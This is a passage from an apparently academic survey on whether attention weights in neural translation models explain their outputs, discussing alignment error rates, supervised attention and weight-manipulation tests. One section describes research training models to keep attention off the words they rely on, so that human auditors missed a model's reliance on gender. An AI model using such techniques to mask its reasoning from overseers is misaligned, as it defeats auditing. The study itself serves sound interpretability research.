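The two versions of "read" have the same mass, but the loss is much higher when one of the linked words gets almost no weight. The lowest possible loss also depends on how many links the annotators gave a word. It is 0 for a word with one link and 0.69 for a word with two. An unlinked word counts as linked to all six German words, so its loss can't go below 1.79. Part of the difference in loss between two classes of words may therefore come from the gold alignment.

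### An alignment that is off by one

Koehn and Knowles scored recurrent translation systems from the University of Edinburgh, each with a single attention mechanism. They had the systems produce their own translations, then used fast_align to align each translation with its source.

| Direction | Match | Probability mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
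| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |

In "Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation", Koehn and Knowles show a German–English sentence in which all the attention links appear to be off by one position, even though the translation quality was high. They had seen equally large divergence between attention and word alignment with other training data, and they say they know of no intuitive explanation.

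The reference links here come from a program, fast_align, which makes many mistakes. In later experiments, its German–English links had an AER of about 27 against human ones. Some of the missing quarter in the other five directions is therefore probably due to fast_align's errors. Those errors can't explain the 14.9%, though, because the score against the same program was 77.2% for the same two languages in the other direction.

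A model error is also unlikely, because a system that really drew every English word from the wrong German word would translate badly. The language pair doesn't seem to be the cause either, because a German–English model that Ghader and Monz trained put 54% of its attention weight on the words that people had linked.

That leaves two ways of misreading the weights. The encoder may have stored each word's information one position away, or the weights at each step may belong to a neighbouring output word, like the one-step shift in transformers. The two look identical on a grid when the words keep the same order in both languages, but differ when the order changes. If the information sat one position to the right, "read" would point to the German full stop and "the" to "Buch". If the weights lagged by one output word, "the" would point to "gelesen" and "book" to "das". Koehn and Knowles report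 no such comparison. A bug in reading out the weights seems unlikely, since the results for the other five directions were normal.

*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) favours the explanation that the encoder passes the relevant information to neighbouring positions, which would let a model learn the off-by-one pattern. This is plausible for these systems because their encoders read the sentence in both directions.

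### What an encoder position contains

In *On Sparsifying Encoder Outputs in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2020) showed how far an encoder can move a word's information. They put a gate on every encoder position that lets the decoder read the position's vector when open and replaces the vector with zeros when closed. They then trained an existing transformer further, with a penalty for each open gate. For English to German, the model closed 46.7% of its gates and lost half a BLEU point (27.6 to 27.1). For Chinese to English, it closed 39.1% and lost 0.3 points. The gates on punctuation closed first, followed by those on function words.

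One simple rule for choosing the positions let the decoder read only the odd-numbered ones, and English–German BLEU was still 26.8. In the running example, this decoder could read "ich", "das" and "gelesen" but not "Buch". It could still write "book" if the encoder had copied the information to "das" or "gelesen". Any link for "book" read from its attention would then be wrong according to the annotators, even though the translation was right.

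This shows what an encoder can learn to do, but an ordinary encoder has less reason to do it because the decoder can read every position. As the gates closed, attention inside the encoder also spread over more words, which suggests that the model had adapted to the restriction.

*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* includes transformers with no encoder. Their decoder reads the embedding of each source word with a position marker added, so a weight on "Buch" applies only to that word. If the encoder's mixing of information across words were the main reason attention differs from human alignment, removing the encoder should make the two match much better.

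| | With encoder | Without encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German–English, BLEU | 32.6 | 29.5 |
| German–English, AER | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Chinese–English, BLEU | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Chinese–English, AER | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Removing the encoder slightly improved attention's agreement with human alignment for German but reduced it for Chinese. In a Finnish–English experiment, the encoder-free model spread its attention over more source words in every layer, presumably to collect the context that an encoder would have supplied. Removing the encoder therefore eliminates one cause of disagreement but seems to add another. The context clearly matters for translation, since a single encoder layer recovered 1.7 of the 3.0 BLEU points that the Finnish–English model had lost.

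Papi and colleagues kept the encoder in their speech models and measured the effect of mixing. They blanked out parts of the recording and, separately, some of the encoder's output vectors, and recorded how much the predictions changed in each case. If mixing were the only problem, attention should match the encoder-vector measurements almost perfectly, since it reads those vectors directly. For their English speech recognition model, averaging over layers, the correlation with attention was 0.58 for the recording and 0.75 for the encoder vectors. In their other models the gain was sometimes as small as 0.03. They treat these correlations as percentages of relevance captured, which is generous because the usual measure of shared variation is the squared correlation, here 0.33 and 0.57.

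Mixing occurs, but it probably explains only a modest part of the disagreement in ordinary models. It is still a good guess for the off-by-one German–English system. Blanking the vector with the highest weight, and then its neighbours, would show which position the system needed.

### Verbs, nouns and their context

Ghader and Monz asked whether attention differs from human alignment because it collects useful information. They trained two recurrent German–English models and compared their attention weights with the RWTH links under force decoding. One model has input feeding: the decoder receives its previous attention-based output as an extra input, which gives it some record of what it has already attended to.

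| | BLEU | AER | Attention loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without input feeding | 23.9 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| With input feeding | 27.2 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GIZA++, both directions combined | | 0.31 | |

The better translator also agrees better with the annotators. With only two models, though, input feeding could have improved both scores independently. Ghader and Monz turned to differences between words in the better model:

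| Class of the English word | Weight on linked German words |
| --- | --- |
| Numerals | 73% |
| Nouns | 68% |
| Adjectives | 66% |
| Verbs | 49% |
| Prepositions | 47% |
| Determiners | 45% |
| Particles | 36% |
| All words | 54% |

(An average weight of 54% implies an average attention loss of at least 0.62 with natural logarithms. The reported 0.25 must be on some other scale and is useful only for comparisons.)

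Verbs had almost twice the attention loss of nouns, yet the model's average prediction loss was lower for verbs. Ghader and Monz conclude that translating a verb requires attention to other parts of the sentence, and that forcing the attention weights onto the aligned word would lose useful information.

The comparison between verbs and nouns is weak evidence that attention to words outside the human alignment helps the model predict verbs. Far more nouns than verbs could fill most slots, so nouns may be harder to predict regardless of attention. The finding that attention loss and prediction loss go together for nouns, but hardly at all for verbs, is better evidence because it compares verbs with other verbs. Even so, it suggests only that attention to words outside the alignment does little harm to verb prediction, not that it helps.

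When the model writes a verb, 16% of the attention weight outside the linked words goes to adverbs and negation, 14% to punctuation, and 9% each to auxiliaries, subjects and objects. Some weight on "ich" and "habe" makes sense when the model is writing "read", since they affect the verb's form and tense. The weight on punctuation is harder to explain, and punctuation is the largest category for nouns (16%) and conjunctions (28%). We can't tell which categories get more than their share without knowing how common each one is in the German sentences.

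Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, put the idea to a sharper test. If attention collects context that the model needs for choosing a word, it should do so most for ambiguous words. The German "Schlange" can mean a snake or a queue, and only the rest of the sentence settles which. They took 6,330 sentences with ambiguous nouns and measured the weight on the noun itself when the model translated it:

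| Model | Ambiguous nouns | All nouns | All words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The researchers had expected the decoder to put the least attention weight on ambiguous nouns, but found the opposite. Both models still translated most of these nouns correctly, so information about the context must have reached the decoder some other way, most likely through the encoder. In *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) trained a classifier to judge from a noun's vector whether a given translation was correct. It did significantly better with the encoder's vectors than with plain word embeddings. When the decoder attends to "Schlange", the encoder's vector for that word already contains evidence about whether it means "snake" or "queue".

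For nouns, then, an attention link can agree with the annotators even when the model used much more than the linked word. Tang and colleagues left out nouns that the model splits into subwords, so the result applies mainly to frequent nouns. For verbs, it is still unclear whether attention gathers context directly. The weights on subjects, objects and auxiliaries are consistent with this, but none of these experiments removed those words to see whether the verb changed.

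### Weight on the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà sorted the alignment errors of a six-layer German–English transformer into five groups. Three groups contain words wrongly linked to the end token or the final punctuation mark. These are words with a German counterpart, words with no direct counterpart, and the later pieces of split words. The other two groups contain function words linked to the next content word and words linked to some other wrong place. The three end-of-sentence groups make up 60.6% of the errors in the best layer for decoder-output alignments, and 38.7% for decoder-input alignments.

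The end token has value vectors of almost zero length in every head of the examined layer, so the decoder can attend to it when it needs little from the source. Attention weights must sum to 1, so the decoder can't give every source token a weight near 0. But if the end token gets 0.9 of the weight, the other tokens share only the remaining 0.1, and attention produces a small vector. Adding this vector barely changes the decoder's running state, which carries the target prefix, so the next word depends mostly on the English already written.

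Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model five times. In one run, the full stop had the near-zero vector instead of the end token. This suggests that training needs some position for this purpose and that the choice between the two is fairly arbitrary. (Language models have similar positions, known as attention sinks.)

To test whether the prefix mattered for these words, the researchers repeatedly added a little random noise to all the source embeddings and measured how much the probability of the output word varied, then did the same with the prefix. In one sentence that begins by addressing "ladies and gentlemen", the prefix contributed heavily to "gentlemen", mostly through "ladies". The first piece of the surname "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the German, while later pieces also drew on the earlier ones. Words with a large contribution from the prefix also had large weights on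 the final tokens.

The pattern across the whole test set is less tidy. These are the percentages of words in each class with more than half of their weight on the final tokens:

| Class | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Prepositions | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Determiners | 9.4% |
| Auxiliaries | 4.5% |

Ferrando and Costa-jussà say that function words are more prone to this. That holds for prepositions and particles, but determiners and auxiliaries, which are also function words, are less prone to it than nouns. Some of the nouns may be later pieces of split words, which would fit the explanation, but the table doesn't list those separately.

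Masking the final tokens lowered the AER by less than a fifth, from 47.7 to 39.3, although the three groups account for three-fifths of the errors. This may be partly because the mask also rules out the correct link between the two full stops, and probably also because many of these words have no good German source to recover. The result still shows that when the model puts a large weight on the end token, it often puts a smaller one on the word that a person would choose.

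Linking "gentlemen" to the end token therefore misreads the weights, because almost nothing came from that token. Correcting the link doesn't accurately explain the word either, if the model took it mostly from "ladies and". This explanation has the best support of any in this literature for a disagreement between attention and human alignment, because it rests on a mechanism that follows from the architecture, on measured vectors and on repeated training runs. The evidence is weaker that a large weight on the end token means the prediction depends on the prefix, because the noise experiment gives details of only one sentence.

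Concentrated attention is also a poor sign of a good explanation. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (Mishra, 2024) scores translation models by how much attention weight falls on fast_align's links and by entropy, which is low when the weight is concentrated on few words. It treats lower entropy and closer agreement with fast_align as signs of more interpretable attention. But when a decoder puts 0.95 of its weight on the end token, entropy is very low and the weights show hardly anything about which source word the output word translates.

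### Counting the prefix along with the source

A method called ALTI+, from *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, measures the contributions of the source and the prefix on one scale. In each decoder layer, the vector after cross-attention is a sum of one vector per source position and one vector from the running state, all rescaled (there is also a constant term). ALTI+ gives each part a contribution according to how close it is to the total:

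$$c_j \propto \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_j\|_1\big)$$

Here *y* is the total, *T_j* is one of the parts, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the total is (3, 1), the sum of (2.5, 0.5) from the running state and (0.5, 0.5) from "Buch". The total has size 4. The running state is at distance 1 from it, so its contribution is 4 − 1 = 3. "Buch" is at distance 3, so its contribution is 4 − 3 = 1. Scaled to sum to 1, these contributions are 0.75 and 0.25.

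The method then divides the running state's 0.75 among the words of the prefix, using the decoder's attention to its own earlier words. It traces the source share back through the encoder in the same way, so that information about "Buch" stored at the position of "das" counts toward "Buch". Multiplying and adding these shares over the layers gives the contribution of every German word and every earlier English word to each predicted word.

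The same calculation, applied to the encoder alone, estimates how much of each position's vector comes from other words. The word at each position contributed 41% of the final encoder vector there in a German–English model, and 47% in a larger model for 100 languages. More than half of each vector therefore came from the rest of the sentence, though no other single word is likely to have contributed as much as the word at that position.

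ALTI+ supports the off-switch explanation with a much larger sample than one sentence. The running state contributed more when the end token received more weight, and the correlation was high in almost every layer. Some of that correlation is built in, because if most of the weight is on a zero vector, the source vectors must be short, and the running state will then make up most of the total whether or not the predicted word depends on it. Li and colleagues' deletion experiment doesn't depend on this arithmetic, and it also found that about 30% of words were prefix-driven.

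The researchers also tested the method on hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. They provoked these by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix, and counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score fell from at least 20 to 3 or below. The source contribution fell sharply in these cases, as it should if the method measures it correctly. The large multilingual model also relied less on the source when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa, for which it had little training data, than into French or Spanish.

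On the alignment test, the cross-attention contributions from ALTI+ had an alignment error rate (AER) of 38.8. Masking the final tokens had achieved 39.3 in a near-identical setup. AER hardly distinguishes the two methods, although only ALTI+ can show that "gentlemen" came from "ladies".

ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward networks between the attention layers. It also stops before the final step that turns the decoder's vector into word probabilities, so, like attention weights, it gives the same result for "have" and "read". Because it only divides up vectors, it can't replace an experiment that tests whether removing a word changes the output.

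### Links that the model contains but attention misses

Li and colleagues looked for alignment information outside the model's attention. Without changing the translation model, they trained a separate matrix to predict links from its embeddings and internal vectors, using fast_align's links as examples. For German to English, the predicted links had an AER of 39.3, compared with 54.0 for attention in its best layer.

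Some of the improvement must come from fast_align's examples, but the translation model also matters. When the same kind of matrix was trained on Chinese–English translation models of different depths, AER fell from 54.5 with a one-layer model to 38.4 with a four-layer model. The examples were the same each time, so the better links must have come from the deeper model. Many of the links that attention gets wrong are evidently still present in the model's vectors. This is evidence that the extraction rule causes part of the disagreement, though it doesn't show that the model uses those links to translate.

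### When the model is wrong

Some disagreements are ordinary mistakes by the model. Li and colleagues give a Chinese sentence whose reference translation says that Basescu, elected president of Romania, "faces challenge" of forming a government. When they forced the model to produce "faces", deletion linked it to the name Basescu instead of the Chinese verb. The model's own translation left out the challenge. Here the human alignment was a good guide to what the model should have used, and the wrong link was a sign of a real failure.

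The model made more errors on words with wrong deletion links under force decoding, and the same holds for its own translations. For source-driven German–English words, its translations lacked 22% of the reference words with a correct link and 39% of those with a wrong one. These percentages overstate the mistakes, since the model may have used a synonym for a missing reference word. They also concern links found by deletion, so they can't show what share of attention's disagreements with human alignment are model errors.

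That share probably depends on the test, because force decoding itself adds disagreements. In Li and colleagues' results, alignment error rate (AER) generally fell as the model's probability for the reference word rose.

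## Training attention to match human alignments or to avoid them

Several research groups saw the gap between attention and word alignment as a fault in the model and tried to remove it through training. Another group later trained attention to avoid the words that an aligner would link. These experiments show how much attention's agreement with word alignment can change while the translations stay much the same.

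### An extra term in the loss

Ordinary training raises the probability of the reference translation and takes no account of alignment. Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, added a term that penalizes attention weights for differing from a given alignment:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \, \Delta(\alpha, \hat{\alpha})$$

Here α stands for the model's attention weights, α̂ for the weights it should have, and λ for how much the difference Δ between them counts. They tried three versions of Δ and got the best translations with cross-entropy, which Ghader and Monz later used as their attention loss. Suppose the model gives "book" a probability of 0.60 and puts a weight of 0.70 on "Buch". The translation part of the loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.51 and the alignment part is −ln 0.70 = 0.36. With λ at 0.3, the value they chose for their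 larger training text, the total is 0.62. Training can reduce this total by raising either the probability of "book" or the attention weight on "Buch".

Nobody has aligned millions of sentences by hand, so the labels usually come from GIZA++. Li calls aligners trained this way "guided". The links must first be converted to weights that sum to 1, as attention weights do. If GIZA++ links "read" to both "habe" and "gelesen", each gets a target weight of 0.5.

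Unlinked words are harder to label. Suppose the English is "I did read the book ." and GIZA++ leaves "did" unlinked. Liu and colleagues would give "did" the label of its nearest linked neighbour, preferring the one on the right, so its attention weight should go to "habe" and "gelesen". *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* (Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah, 2016) would assign all of that weight to the end token. The two models would learn quite different attention for the same word, and each would be correct according to its own labels.

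### Mixed effects on translation

A third group, from eBay and RWTH Aachen, used the same kind of loss for product listings and TED talk transcripts (Chen, Matusov and colleagues, 2016, *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*). All three groups used recurrent models with a single attention mechanism.

| Study and test set | Training pairs | BLEU without | BLEU with |
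| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, Chinese–English news, 2005 | 1.8 million | 35.3 | 37.8 |
| The same, 2006 | 1.8 million | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| The same, 2008 | 1.8 million | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, Chinese–English travel phrases | 30,000 | 35.9 | 40.7 |
| Mi and colleagues, Chinese–English, 2006 | 5 million | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| The same, 2008 news | 5 million | 30.2 | 32.4 |
| The same, 2008 web text | 5 million | 27.5 | 28.6 |
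| Chen, Matusov and colleagues, English–French product titles | 516,000 | 18.6 | 20.9 |
| Chen, Matusov and colleagues, German–English TED talks | 165,000 | 23.4 | 23.8 |

BLEU rose in every test, and it rose most with the smallest training text. On the TED talks, the gain was small, and a measure based on edit counts got slightly worse, rising from 60.1 to 60.8 (lower is better).

Agreement with human links also improved modestly. In Liu and colleagues' models, the AER fell from 50.6 to 43.3, compared with 30.6 for GIZA++, which had supplied the labels.

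Some of the results from Mi and colleagues count against the conclusion that better alignment caused the better translations. They tried three sets of labels of increasing quality, the best from an aligner trained on 67,000 hand-aligned sentences, and found no significant difference in translation. They also trained a model in stages, first training the encoder, the attention mechanism and the decoder's state for alignment only, then freezing them and training the remaining layers to translate. On the 2006 test set, this model's BLEU score was 28.6, seven points below that of the model with no alignment training, although its agreement with human links was slightly higher (a balanced F-measure of 47.4 against 45.8). Better alignment can therefore accompany much worse translation, though human-like attention may not have caused the drop, because the encoder was frozen too.

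In two of the studies, attention also affected the output through a separate step. When the model produced an unknown-word token, this step found the source word with the largest attention weight and copied or translated it. Chen, Matusov and colleagues also used it to restore numbers and product codes, which are common in product listings. More accurate attention improves this step directly, regardless of how the network itself uses the weights, so part of the gain on product titles may come from this step. Liu and colleagues don't describe a step like this.

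### A system in which the link matters

*Alignment-Based Neural Machine Translation* (Alkhouli, Bretschner and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that doesn't use attention. One network proposes a source position for the next word, and a second network predicts the word from the nine source words centred on that position and the previous five words of the translation. Choosing another position changes the second network's input, so the alignment link is part of the computation, as it was in the IBM models.

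The system did about as well as an attention-based one. It had a BLEU score of 33.8 to the attention-based system's 32.9 on one German–English test set, and 30.0 to 29.8 on another. One characteristic failure involved the German verb "zurückgehen" ("go back"), which can split into "gehen" and "zurück". In one sentence the two parts were too far apart to fit in a single window, so the system wrote only "go".

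Even here, a link shows only where the window was centred, not which words in it the network used. If the system links "book" to "Buch" in "ich habe das Buch gelesen .", the window of nine covers the whole sentence, so the network could have used information from any of the six tokens.

### One trained head among many

Researchers can train one of a transformer's attention heads to align words without training the others to do so. Alkhouli, Bretschner and Ney (2018), in *On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*, added an alignment head to a transformer. They simulated a user who supplies dictionary entries for the translation to follow. The dictionary raised BLEU by up to 3.8 points with the extra head and by 2.4 without it.

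Garg, Peitz and colleagues at Apple did the most thorough study of this kind in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*. They arbitrarily picked one head in the second-to-last decoder layer and added a cross-entropy term for its attention weights alone, so that the model would be free to use that head's output or rely on the other heads.

The first labels came from an ordinary model's own attention, averaged over the heads of that layer and symmetrized. Of these links, 94% were correct, but they covered only 30% of the sure links. Words without a label added nothing to the alignment loss, so the head learned alignment from the labeled words and had to generalize to the rest.

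They then let the decoder run twice for each training sentence. One pass hides the later target words, as translation requires, and supplies the translation loss. The other sees the whole translation and supplies the alignment loss. In a last version they replaced the labels with links from GIZA++. For large models trained on 5.2 million sentence pairs, the results were:

| | AER, German to English | BLEU | AER, English to German | BLEU |
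| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.5 | 28.7 |
| One head trained on the model's own links | 31.1 | 33.1 | 32.2 | 28.5 |
| The same, aligning with the whole translation visible | 21.2 | 33.2 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| The same, trained on GIZA++ links | 17.5 | 33.1 | 19.8 | 28.8 |
| GIZA++ | 19.0 | | 21.3 | |

For German to English, the AER fell by almost 50 points and BLEU stayed within 0.1. If AER measured how well attention explains a model, the last model would be far easier to explain than the first, although the two translate equally well. That may be true, but the results would be the same if the trained head aligned words separately from the translation and the other heads went on translating as before.

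The lowest error rates also come from a pass that the model doesn't use to translate. In that pass, the decoder's input includes the whole translation, so it already contains "book" when the head aligns that word with "Buch". The attention weights are different in the pass that produces the translation.

Garg and colleagues also found that during ordinary training for English to German, the AER was lowest in the fifth epoch (the fifth run through the training text), at 42.7, and had risen to 66.5 in the finished model. So training for translation alone first moved this layer's attention towards human links and then a long way back.

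### An accurate aligner with no effect on the translation

In Garg and colleagues' model, the trained head at least feeds into the translation. Chen and colleagues, who introduced SHIFT-ATT, went on to build an aligner that does not. They took a finished translation model, froze every parameter and attached a small attention module, SHIFT-AET, to the third decoder layer. At each step, the module compares the decoder's state *z* with the encoder's vectors *h*:

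$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(h\,G_n^K)(z\,G_n^Q)^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

This is ordinary attention with *N* heads and new key and query matrices, except that there are no values to average, so the module stops at the weights. Chen and colleagues trained it on symmetrized SHIFT-ATT links, and it added 1.4% to the number of parameters. The table gives AER in percent, after symmetrization:

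| | SHIFT-ATT (the labels) | SHIFT-AET | GIZA++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German–English | 17.9 | 15.4 | 17.8 |
| French–English | 6.6 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Romanian–English | 23.9 | 21.2 | 26.0 |
| Chinese–English | 20.2 | 17.2 | 18.5 |

SHIFT-AET beat GIZA++ on all four pairs and also beat the method that had produced its labels. (That is less odd than it sounds, since training on many noisy examples tends to average out the noise. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020) describes the same effect: a single model trained on links with an AER of 17.9 reached 16.0.)

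But deleting the module would not change the model's translations or their probabilities, because nothing the module computes goes back into the network. If someone trained the module on deliberately wrong links, with every link moved one word to the right, its AER would be terrible, but the frozen model would still translate as before. Since the same computation could come with either an excellent or a terrible AER, the score cannot measure how well we understand that computation.

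SHIFT-AET reads the model's internal states, and its success shows that those states contain enough information to recover which words correspond. An explanation doesn't have to take part in the process it describes, but SHIFT-AET was never trained to identify which source words influenced the model's output. Its training labels combined links from attention weights, computed after the model had already chosen each word, with links from a second model that translates in the other direction. If SHIFT-AET links "book" to the German word that made the model write it, this is because the annotators' choice happened to match the model's, and checking whether they match would require a separate experiment.

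An outside program can make alignment links affect a translation. In Chen and colleagues' dictionary experiment, such a program replaces words according to their links. German–English BLEU was 34.8 with links from SHIFT-AET, half a point higher than with links from SHIFT-ATT. When a word is replaced, its link is part of the reason the new word appears. The link explains the program's decision, but not why the translation model had proposed a different word.

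### Fitting the weights to a given word

Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, had also added an attention layer to a frozen model, but their layer predicts the next target word. It does so from a weighted average of source vectors alone, without adding the decoder's running state. This ties the attention weights to the prediction more closely than in an ordinary transformer. However, the system does not use this layer's prediction when translating.

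Like all decoder-output weights, these don't depend on the next word, so Zenkel and colleagues adjust them afterwards. If the next word is "read", they compute how changing each weight would affect the layer's probability for "read", then move the weights slightly in the direction that raises that probability. They repeat this three times. If the word were "have", the weights would move differently.

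| German–English, both directions combined | AER |
| --- | --- |
| Average of all ordinary attention weights | 50.9 |
| Added layer | 27.1 |
| Added layer, weights adjusted to the given word | 21.2 |
| The same adjustment from random weights | 61.3 |
| GIZA++ | 21.4 |

Unlike the original weights, the adjusted weights show which source words would have made the added layer more likely to predict "read", even if the translation model was about to write "have". Neither network produced them in a forward run, and they don't have to sum to 1.

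With random starting weights, raising the probability of the right word did not by itself lead to the right source word. Most of the alignment therefore seems to come from the starting weights, although three adjustment steps may have been too few to get far from a random start.

### Training attention to avoid the linked words

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked how little weight a model can put on a word while still using it. They marked certain input words as impermissible and added a penalty to the training loss:

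$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\Big)$$

*I* is the set of impermissible words. When λ is 1, the penalty is 1.20 for a total attention weight of 0.70 on these words and 0.05 for a total weight of 0.05. The penalty applies only to the attention weights, so it doesn't stop the model from using the words in other ways.

For translation, they used a recurrent English-to-German model and Multi30K, a collection of image descriptions. For each target word, the impermissible words were the source words that fast_align linked to it. When the model produced "Buch", it therefore had to keep its attention off "book". For comparison, they trained models that weighted all source words equally and models with no attention. Each figure is an average over five runs.

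| Attention | Weight on linked words | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 20.6% | 24.4 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | 7.0% | 23.7 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 1.1% | 20.6 |
| Equal weights | 5.9% | 18.5 |
| None | 0% | 14.9 |

With the smaller penalty, the model put hardly more weight on the linked words than equal weighting would, yet it lost only 0.7 BLEU points. Its weights must have carried useful information, since equal weighting lowered the score by 5.9 points, but a person reading them would have looked for that information in the wrong places. With the larger penalty, the model lost 3.8 points. Pruthi and colleagues describe this as retaining the original performance, which overstates the result. The ordinary model is also an odd starting point, because it put only a fifth of its weight on the linked words, while Ghader and Monz's model put 54% on human-linked words.

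Artificial tasks, such as reversing a sequence of symbols, give cleaner evidence because each output symbol depends on one input symbol, which is known without guesses from an aligner or annotator. Models trained with the larger penalty reversed sequences with 99.8% accuracy while giving the correct input symbol 0.01% of the attention weight. Models without attention reached 84.1% accuracy.

Pruthi and colleagues investigated how information passed through the models. Some models attended one or two positions away from the right one, which works because a recurrent encoder passes information between neighbours. Others put all their weight on the first position. Which pattern a model learned depended on its random starting values. In a separate task, classifying biographies by gender, a recurrent model still got over 99% right after the researchers set its attention to the pronouns to zero.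 Accuracy fell to about 50% for a simpler model that could not pass information between words before attention. That model had learned longer vectors for the pronouns, so that a tiny weight still had an effect. The norm-based measure of Kobayashi and colleagues should detect the longer vectors, but it would miss the shift to a neighbouring position.

Training with the penalty misled people about what the model used. Three graduate students looked at highlighted attention weights from a model that relied partly on gender to distinguish surgeons from physicians. With ordinary attention, they judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the penalty, they judged that it had influenced none, although the model was about as accurate and still relied on gender.

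The result from Pruthi and colleagues proves that a model can rely heavily on a word while giving it little attention weight. An auditor who receives a model from someone with a reason to hide something therefore can't rely on its attention weights. The result doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models, since an ordinary loss doesn't reward keeping weight off useful words. Pruthi and colleagues call it an open question whether ordinary attention weights give any insight, and say that any insight would depend on knowing the training objective.

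The workarounds can also arise in ordinary training. The German–English system that Koehn and Knowles examined was trained without a penalty, and it translated well even though its attention was one position off. How often this happens has to be measured.

### What training for agreement leaves open

Ordinary training does not reward a translation model for matching human alignments. If the model attends to "Buch" when it produces "book", a natural explanation is that it uses that position to find the word it has to translate. But if researchers add a loss term that trains attention to match the alignments, that term is enough to explain the match. The alignment error rate (AER) should then be low whether or not the model relies on the aligned words, so a low AER is not evidence that attention faithfully explains the model's output.

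However, training can change what a model uses as well as what its weights look like. In Liu and colleagues' recurrent model, the attention-weighted average is the decoder's main source of information about the Chinese sentence at each step, so moving weight from one word to another changes what the decoder receives. The gains in BLEU suggest that the computation did change. Supervised attention might therefore be more faithful than ordinary attention.

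If training attention to match human alignments improves translations, that doesn't prove that the alignments themselves helped. A similar dispute arose over visual question answering systems, which answer questions about pictures. Some researchers trained these systems to rely on the regions that people considered relevant, which raised accuracy on one benchmark from 40.1% to between 48% and 49%. But *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports that training on random regions also improved accuracy, even when the regions changed in every epoch, so the gain didn't require the regions to be relevant. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that noisy labels had hidden the real benefits. In one dataset, more than half of the objects marked as relevant because of their location were irrelevant.

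Both points carry over to translation. Mi and colleagues found that better labels hardly helped, as one would expect if the extra loss worked partly by steadying training. GIZA++ makes many mistakes in Chinese, so a model that relied faithfully on its alignment links would sometimes rely on the wrong word.

Removing the words a model was trained to attend to would settle whether it relies on them, if its performance were compared with that of an ordinary model missing the same words. *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (2021) comes close to this test. It studies models that read surrounding text as well as the current sentence, including some with extra training to attend to the context that supports a translation choice. The models were tested on whether they preferred a correct translation to an incorrect one. Hiding the supporting context made little difference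 to the ordinary model but greatly reduced the accuracy of the specially trained ones. Those models had evidently learned to use the context, which no attention score could have shown.

For word alignment, the same experiment would need one model with ordinary training, one trained on GIZA++ links and one trained on shuffled links. For each, a researcher would blank out "Buch" and record how far the probability of "book" falls. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.10 in all three, the alignment training changed the attention weights but not how much the model relies on "Buch". A larger fall only in the model trained on GIZA++ links would mean that the training had changed what the model uses. Also blanking out the encoder's vector at the position of "Buch" would show whether the information reaches the decoder from the position that receives the attention weight. The result would be most informative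 if the models had not also been trained to pass this test.

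## Changing attention weights to see whether the translation changes

If a model produced "book" because it gave "Buch" an attention weight of 0.70, then moving that weight to another word should change the output. To test this, researchers can stop the model at the step where it predicts "book", overwrite the attention weights, and let the decoder finish the step with the encoder's vectors and the target prefix unchanged. The test needs no gold alignment, so it is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against judging faithfulness by human labels. It is also narrower than deleting "Buch" from the input, which changes every vector the encoder produces.

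### Different weights, same prediction

The test became well known through a dispute about tasks other than translation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

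On film reviews, attention agreed only weakly with a gradient-based measure, with a rank correlation of 0.37. The correlation rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that encodes each word separately, which suggests that the agreement was weak partly because the recurrent encoder mixes information from different words.

To test the second property, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights α′ as different as possible from the original weights α:

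$$\text{maximize } \text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |\hat{y}'_k - \hat{y}_k| \le \epsilon$$

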